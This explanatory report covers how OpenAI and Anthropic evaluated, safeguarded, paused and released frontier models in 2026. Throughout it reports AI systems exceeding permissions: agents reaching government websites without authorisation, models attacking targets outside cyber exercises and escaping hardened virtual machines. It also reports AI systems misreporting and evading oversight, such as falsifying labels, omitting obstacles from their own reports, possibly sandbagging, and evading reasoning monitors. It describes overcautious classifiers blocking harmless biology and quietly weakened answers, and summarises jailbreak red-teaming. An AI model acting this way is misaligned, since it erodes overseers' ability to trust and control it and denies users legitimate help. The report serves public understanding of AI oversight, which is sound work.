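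The halving may overstate the improvement because OpenAI judged misalignment in the replayed coding tasks by reading the chain of thought. If Astra writes down fewer incriminating thoughts than Sol did, the monitor will raise fewer flags even if the two models behave the same way. This problem doesn't affect the honeypot and message-board results, because testers counted what the models did.

OpenAI intends to make monitorability a release condition of sorts. It says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. At the launch its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would "withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence". Transformer asked what the limit could be if Astra had not reached it. The complaint is fair, because nobody outside the company knows the limit, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps to it. Some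 of OpenAI's staff were also uneasy. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, because monitorability is a core part of the company's strategy and has no good substitute.

### Models that recognise a test

An alignment evaluation is informative only if the model would act the same way outside the test. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or may behave worse because it treats the situation as having no real consequences. OpenAI calls reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored "metagaming", and suggests treating results from runs that contain it much like results from a test whose answers were in the model's training data.

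Astra often mentions in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. In Apollo's tests, it did so in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the second-highest. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's rate was only 9.6%, which is a good argument for basing audits on ordinary work. The replay was still imperfect, since the rate in the original conversations was 0.76%. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real conversation from each pair, Sol chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

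The more often a model recognises tests, the more this can distort the results. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of them. Its failure rate on tests it doesn't recognise is then the measured rate divided by (1 − r). If the model recognises half of the tests, a measured rate of 0.17% means a true rate of 0.34%, which is a small change. If it recognises 99% of them, the same measured rate means a true rate of 17%.

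The dispute over Astra is therefore mostly about whether it recognizes tests without showing this in its written reasoning. OpenAI removed every coding task in which Astra or Sol had shown signs of awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, so recognition that shows up in the reasoning can't explain the remaining gap. Silent recognition still could, and testers have less to find when a model writes less. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, went further and said he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety-related tasks it did not like. Nobody has shown that it does, and UK AISI looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research and found none.

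Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In UK AISI's simulated cyber challenges, where Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, its reasoning often considered whether the environment was fake and sometimes pointed out real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on a live network. But UK AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that is less careful whenever it thinks it is being tested is dangerous if it can be wrong about that. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber testing, most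 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Testers can learn more by changing a single feature of a test and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes, as Apollo did with its data-labelling task. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. When the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs, where the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. The explanation clearly made a difference, but these results alone aren't enough to tell why. It may have made Astra more careful about the harm, or it may have made the purpose of the test more obvious.

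The possibility that a model suspected it was being tested generally casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. If a model deceives its testers, the developer has a reason to hold it back even if it suspected a test, because the model may mistake real use for a test and behave the same way.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on this kind of evidence. On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, it confirmed that it would not release the new model in October as planned. Saachi Jain blamed the model's deception and overreach, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. She explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

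Persistence also makes an agent more valuable to customers, who want it to keep going after the first error message, but it becomes a fault when that message denies the agent permission. OpenAI could not filter out this problem the way it filters dangerous requests, because the user's request may be ordinary.

A week before the decision, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Industry executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it. These pressures may have made caution easier, so it is hard to tell how much the test results alone influenced the decision.

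Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes an abandoned release, while Japan Today calls it a delay. OpenAI did not hold back a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers Terra and includes the refused-command and honeypot tests among its alignment evaluations.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI had planned a launch in October, so customers got a new Astra model two to seven weeks later than planned. OpenAI has not said publicly what it changed between 6.1 and 6.2. It may have retrained the blocked model or started from a different version. Without 6.1's scores, outsiders cannot tell how far short that model fell or how much better 6.2 is.

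The published results for 6.2 suggest that OpenAI may require a new model to behave no worse overall than the last one it released. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that 6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But 6.2 was worse in some respects: it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its own work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released it anyway, two months after Pachocki had promised a limit on that kind of decline.

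Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks that unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve. Models are recognising tests more often, which is some evidence that the tests are becoming more misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI research, so the same rate of misbehaviour could now do more damage.

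### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic tries to combine its evidence into an argument about the overall risk from its models. Its first attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside it. METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, though it thought the evidence could still support the old rating.

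METR published its review of that judgement on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But it reached that view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

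Anthropic had disclosed several of its own lapses. Among them, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, were training that exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Grading pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence of what the model is doing.

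METR's reasoning makes the case for release depend largely on capability. If the models are safe mainly because they could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried, alignment evaluations add little to the case, and the argument weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic would eventually have to replace it with evidence that its models would not try, and METR found the current evidence for that inadequate. METR's agreement also covers only the position in July, and Anthropic published the system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November.

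## How safeguards are tested and what they cost users

METR accepted Anthropic's low rating mainly because of limited capability. That reason doesn't apply to a model that has crossed a capability threshold, so the case for releasing it has to rest on its safeguards. The decision then depends on the risk that remains once the safeguards are working, called residual risk.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, because it thought the model was too good at finding software flaws for general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, although the underlying model was at least as capable. Anthropic said that it had improved the safeguards in the meantime and that they were "now robust enough for a general release".

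OpenAI judges residual risk by how much expertise, time and money Astra would save an attacker trying to cause specific disasters. For cyber attacks, these include a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls, and a break-in to international finance that costs billions. The standard can therefore be met even if some forbidden answers get through. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single forbidden answer because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That reasoning applies less well to cyber attacks, where one working exploit can be used against many targets.

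Developers use several layers of safeguards because each one sometimes fails. Two layers that each miss 10% of dangerous requests would together miss only 1% if their failures were independent, but still 10% if both missed the same requests. OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to miss the same requests.

### What each layer catches and misses

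The first safeguard is the model's own training. On OpenAI's most severe biology prompts, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943. Trained refusals work well against openly dangerous requests, but they are weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and against people who hide why they want the answer.

Misuse classifiers are separate models, so a prompt that works on the main model must also get past them. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model checks the answer against OpenAI's policy and can block it. For higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the main model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, and can pause an answer midway for a closer check. Anthropic relies on its classifiers so heavily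 that it paused general releases in November because of them.

A classifier's main weakness is that it assesses a request without identifying who sent it. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It blocks prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing, where a company hires someone to break into its own systems. A hired tester and a criminal may type the same words. Anthropic also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems, and tries not to block ordinary work such as debugging.

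Account restrictions also use some information about the user. OpenAI moves accounts that look risky to a stricter setting, where Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber help it normally gives. Vetted security teams can get a looser setting. Using account history catches people whose requests look acceptable individually but whose past activity does not. It can miss an attacker who splits the work among several accounts or takes over a trusted one.

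When Astra itself oversteps, for instance by transferring sensitive data without permission, OpenAI relies on the monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so it may not stop the agent before it does harm. For some requests through OpenAI's programming interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't piece the agent's steps together or pause it automatically. OpenAI doesn't use the monitor on another interface at all because, it says, Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

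OpenAI later analyzes activity across sessions and accounts for patterns that no single request would reveal. It can then suspend or ban an account, sometimes after a person has reviewed it. A ban can't undo an attack that has already succeeded. The analysis also requires stored data, which many business customers don't want a supplier to keep.

### How developers attack their own safeguards

OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which is the most quoted figure for its robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra's failure rate was about four-fifths lower.

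The comparison probably favors Astra. OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak sets, presumably including this one, from prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so an earlier model was bound to do badly. But OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed sets from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, which somewhat reduces the risk that Astra learned to resist only the attackers used in its training.

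OpenAI also runs such tests on the model's trained refusals alone, without the classifiers and other production safeguards, so 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would work against the finished product. Because every prompt is an attack, the test does not measure how often Astra refuses harmless requests.

Running a fixed test set once also doesn't measure how well a model resists repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker may learn from each refusal. OpenAI therefore runs a harder test in which the attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test.

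OpenAI tested the whole system by running automated attackers against Astra with its safeguards switched on. One measured part of this work took about 200,000 hours on A100-class chips, or nearly 23 years on a single chip, counting only the computing used to run Astra. Much of the testing used Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which customers can't see. The attackers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these, but there are probably more. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some jailbreaks that work across many requests, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

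OpenAI also retested old weaknesses (regression testing), because retraining a model can undo an earlier fix. It used ExploitBench, a benchmark on which Astra can otherwise score 100%, to try previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of known attacks. None of these attempts produced an exploit that counted toward the score.

Four private red-teaming organisations, which specialise in attacking AI systems, then tried to bypass the safeguards. OpenAI let them see which stage had blocked each attempt. They looked for jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model able to do the task, because some bypasses also make it much less competent. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria, which is encouraging, though OpenAI has not published how long they had.

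In SecureBio's tests, Astra refused 82.9% of the biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%, so some of the extra protection came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

Fable 5 had a similar record before its launch. Outside testers in Anthropic's bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. UK AISI, however, made progress towards one in a brief session. Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The report led to the export controls that took the model offline.

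Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several models weaker than Fable 5 could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. This suggests that the earlier testers had not missed a route to Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts routine coding more often.

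Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, to give companies and governments a common basis for discussion. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The first factor changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

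### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Before launching Astra, OpenAI warned customers that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. The safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. A user of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review the interrupted action and continue, but a task run through the programming interface stops.

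Even an accurate classifier can block many more legitimate requests than dangerous ones when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones (0.005 × 999,900), so under 2% of its blocks are correct.

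The developer can make the classifier stricter or looser. The figures for the other two settings are invented as well.

| Setting | Dangerous requests stopped | Dangerous requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 80 | 20 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Original: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
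| Stricter: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 2% | 99 | 1 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |

Stricter settings block more legitimate requests for each additional dangerous one they stop. Moving from the looser setting to the original one stops 15 more dangerous requests and blocks about 4,000 more legitimate ones, or about 267 for each dangerous request stopped. Moving from the original to the stricter setting stops only 4 more and blocks another 15,000, or 3,750 for each. Irritating those users is easily justified if one of the four requests would have helped somebody build a biological weapon, but clearly not if all four would have produced something already in a textbook.

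Most of the classifier's blocks in the example are wrong because dangerous requests are so rare. Among users who send one dangerous request in every 100, about 66% of its blocks would be correct. Developers therefore have a good reason to reserve the strictest settings for suspicious accounts, provided they can identify those accounts.

### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

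Anthropic softened the effect by having a weaker model answer. At launch, when the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 replied instead and the user saw a notice. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions switched to the weaker model.

Some subjects were affected far more than that average suggests. An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool. The classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked 11 of the 15 on virology and none on computer security, philosophy or mathematics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but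 Anthropic later confirmed that it had launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked".

Researchers who compare models had trouble working out what they were measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in the newsletter The Batch, reports the testing company Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions that safeguards blocked, and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. The first score partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers. The second fairly measures what a scientist could get from Fable 5 alone, but not how capable the model is.

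The angriest complaints were about a safeguard that users couldn't see. Fable 5 also limited its help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, by giving deliberately weaker answers without saying so. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

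Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. In a fuller explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, it said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. Fewer false positives are a real advantage, but users may still rely on an answer without knowing it has been weakened. If they saw a block, they could rephrase the question or use another model. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. Anthropic has kept a version of the restriction for a narrow set of tasks.

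The biology classifier took longer to fix. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to train the classifier, asked experts to comment, and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the new version cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Students and doctors benefited most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered switches, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

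Anthropic defended the original setting by saying the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Blocking nearly all of biology let it release the model sooner to everyone else, but left biologists unable to use it for most work in their field.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how the arrangement now works for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Opus 4.8 handles offensive cyber requests, and the newer Opus 5 handles those on biology and AI development. Neither responds to attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing sensitive. Users can turn switching off, but a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

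Some users also pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, including those its biology classifier stops. Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and applies to the categories where false positives are rarest.

Opus 5's safeguards interrupt users less than Fable 5's do, and cyber requests to Opus 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 less often. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage system in which a probe checks the model's activations on every request and sends only flagged requests to a second check. Anthropic also kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, so the model may need less protection.

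### Thirty days of stored data

With Fable 5, Anthropic also began to keep all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when a customer reaches the models through another company's cloud. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store their prompts and answers. Ordinary subscribers noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

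Anthropic keeps the data for the last layer of its safeguards. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. The company says it does not train models on this data. Staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and Anthropic records each access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the material or must keep it by law.

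Despite those limits, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions. Many companies in regulated industries also found the models difficult to use because contracts and rules restrict who may hold their clients' information.

In September Anthropic offered a compromise designed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a company can keep the stored data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the data for misuse, but nobody at Anthropic has to read it. The warnings go to the customer's staff, and the customer then has to investigate its own employees and agents.

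Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable for their internal business without any data retention. *Covered Models* still listed this temporary option in November, after the release of Fable 5.2. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' interactions, but Anthropic had argued in September that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it was not enough. It presumably thinks that established companies are unlikely attackers, but one of its reasons for storing the data was that criminals steal such companies' credentials.

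## How companies decide to release, delay or pause

Tests and safeguards give a company evidence about its model, but people at the company have to decide whether that evidence is good enough. Of the three leading developers' processes, OpenAI's is the easiest for outsiders to follow.

OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI described this arrangement in August 2026 while denying a newspaper report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. OpenAI then publishes a system card with the test results and its conclusion.

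OpenAI's board can overrule the company's leadership. In 2024 the company gave the board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay launches over safety concerns (Peters, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*). Executives brief the committee on the tests of each major model, so it may never hear about a problem that they consider minor. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the nonprofit that used to run OpenAI kept full control only over safety and security decisions. But it was Altman, Pachocki and Jain who explained the pauses of 2026 to the public, and the committee's role in them is unclear.

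Altman also has to answer to investors, and pressure to launch on time can reach the people who run the tests. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned top executives that security around unreleased models was inadequate. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on schedule, according to a New York Times investigation that appeared in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, and said that it rushed from one launch to the next and left too little room for care (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

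Anthropic's policy of October 2024 gave the final decision on releasing a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy. Staff wrote one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. If the two officers decided to release the model, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, before the release, but they did not need the approval of either. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since and now publishes risk reports as well as system cards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also answered to public shareholders since the company's shares began trading in November 2026.

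Google DeepMind's process is harder to trace. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that reaches an early-warning threshold needs a response plan, which Google's governance bodies review and approve. The framework lists three councils as examples, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, but does not specify which one makes the final decision. Google does publish safety reports on its models, such as the one on Gemini 4 Argon, so outsiders can see the evidence more easily than they can see how Google reaches a decision.

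### Why the checks moved ahead of release

Companies first built these procedures around release because that is when people outside the company get access to a model. In July 2026, OpenAI learned in two ways that applying them at release was too late.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model trained to work on a task for a long time. Some of its staff had been trying out the model, and it failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted, and a short test includes few of them. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. It then restored limited access.

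The Hugging Face breach was worse because it happened during a test, and a check before release can't prevent harm caused by the check itself. Models in development may also be more dangerous than finished ones, since they may not have finished safety and alignment training.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which is tied to Californian and European law, applies to models released outside the company but only "in some cases" to models used inside it. By 18 November, OpenAI had set out separate protections for research, internal use and external release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The protections for internal use include the alignment evaluations that Astra had to pass before OpenAI's staff could use it widely.

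During research, OpenAI now keeps models in environments with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output must then end within 35 seconds (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the problem.

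A drawback of earlier checks is that outsiders see less of them. The public may never learn that a model existed if it fails during training, whereas a failure just before launch leaves a gap in the release schedule that reporters ask about.

### OpenAI's pauses in August

In August OpenAI had several kinds of work on hold, and news reports often treated them as a single pause. Two involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

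| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | From the Hugging Face breach until staff had cleared each type of work, sometimes after changes |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including Astra | Two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Until it did; a "significant number" of jobs were still paused on 18 August |
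| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connects the pause to that rule. The rule can explain the restrictions on Astra, but OpenAI had announced no Critical finding for the model in the largest run. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Altman giving another reason, that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before it went ahead with the largest one, though no published threshold required it to wait for that evidence.

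The pauses did little to slow the next product. Altman said at the time that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pauses would affect "further-out releases". Astra came out six days after the largest run restarted.

The new monitoring may set OpenAI back more than the two weeks did. The company estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could therefore do only about 83% (1/1.2) as much of that work as before. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. An agent could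 therefore keep going for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, a long time for a model that can break into an operating system in under 12 hours.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that if OpenAI stops the runs in which it catches a model hacking and continues training with the rest, it may be selecting for models that are better at fooling the monitor. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful about this but still had details to work out. Mowshowitz, who relays the exchange, approves of the monitoring but thinks it can't make up for a misaligned model.

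People also disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. Joshua Saxe called the pause the work of "a rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest", because models that break out of their containers are less useful and expose their owner to lawsuits. Mowshowitz largely accepts this, and adds that OpenAI and presumably its rivals have had training runs fail before. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports a more cynical worry among online commenters, that a company could cite safety to explain away a run that was simply going badly. Outsiders could not have told the difference. Self-interest doesn't make the August pause less real, but because carrying on was also bad for business, the pause gives little indication of what OpenAI would do if only other people were at risk.

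OpenAI restarted training on 28 August, but paused training of its most advanced models again in September after its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. On 23 October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the defences it was using as it resumed frontier training. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack its own containment, and they had escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI was better off discovering these weaknesses in an exercise, but it ran the exercise months after it had begun training models with these skills.

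### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to state a claim, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. With only a list of test scores, readers have to work out for themselves what the scores imply.

A developer might claim that a model will not reach the internet without permission during a training run. The developer could argue that training discourages the model from trying, that the sandbox would hold if it did try, and that monitoring would catch an escape in time to stop it. If a tester then finds a hole in the sandbox, everyone can see which part of the argument has failed and how much now depends on the other two.

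OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company now believes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because more capable models can behave in new ways, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

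OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. After the team responsible for a training run has written its case, someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The first team must reply. The documents then go to senior leaders, including a head of research or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

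A single worried reviewer can veto a run, which makes it easier to stop than it would be under a majority vote. But the reviewers are all senior employees of the company, and some are also responsible for making its research succeed. OpenAI tries to counter this by holding the leader of each run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and by including that responsibility in performance reviews. The board's safety committee can also see the documents, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check them.

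Some of the guidelines don't leave the decision to reviewers. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. This goes further than a one-off approval, which would stay in force whatever the company learned later.

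OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice. That autumn it dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and write that they kept to the company's norms for working with outsiders. They warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI may see the events differently, but dissent reports are of little use if the employees writing them fear being fired.

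### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed some of its work, but news accounts disagreed about which work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a pause in release, but reports that Anthropic had pushed back training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay in pretraining.

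In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of data, so this model was far from release. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

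The essay describes two other delays unrelated to the six weeks. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. That pause has no fixed length, and customers will notice it first. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

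Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. He estimates that Chinese developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, so the same delay would reduce a lead of that size by about an eighth to a quarter.

These figures assume that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes, asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that faking such a public statement would be dangerous, because someone inside the company would expose it. That is a reasonable reason to doubt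 that the company lied outright, but it is less persuasive if the delay was partly convenient, since insiders would have little to expose.

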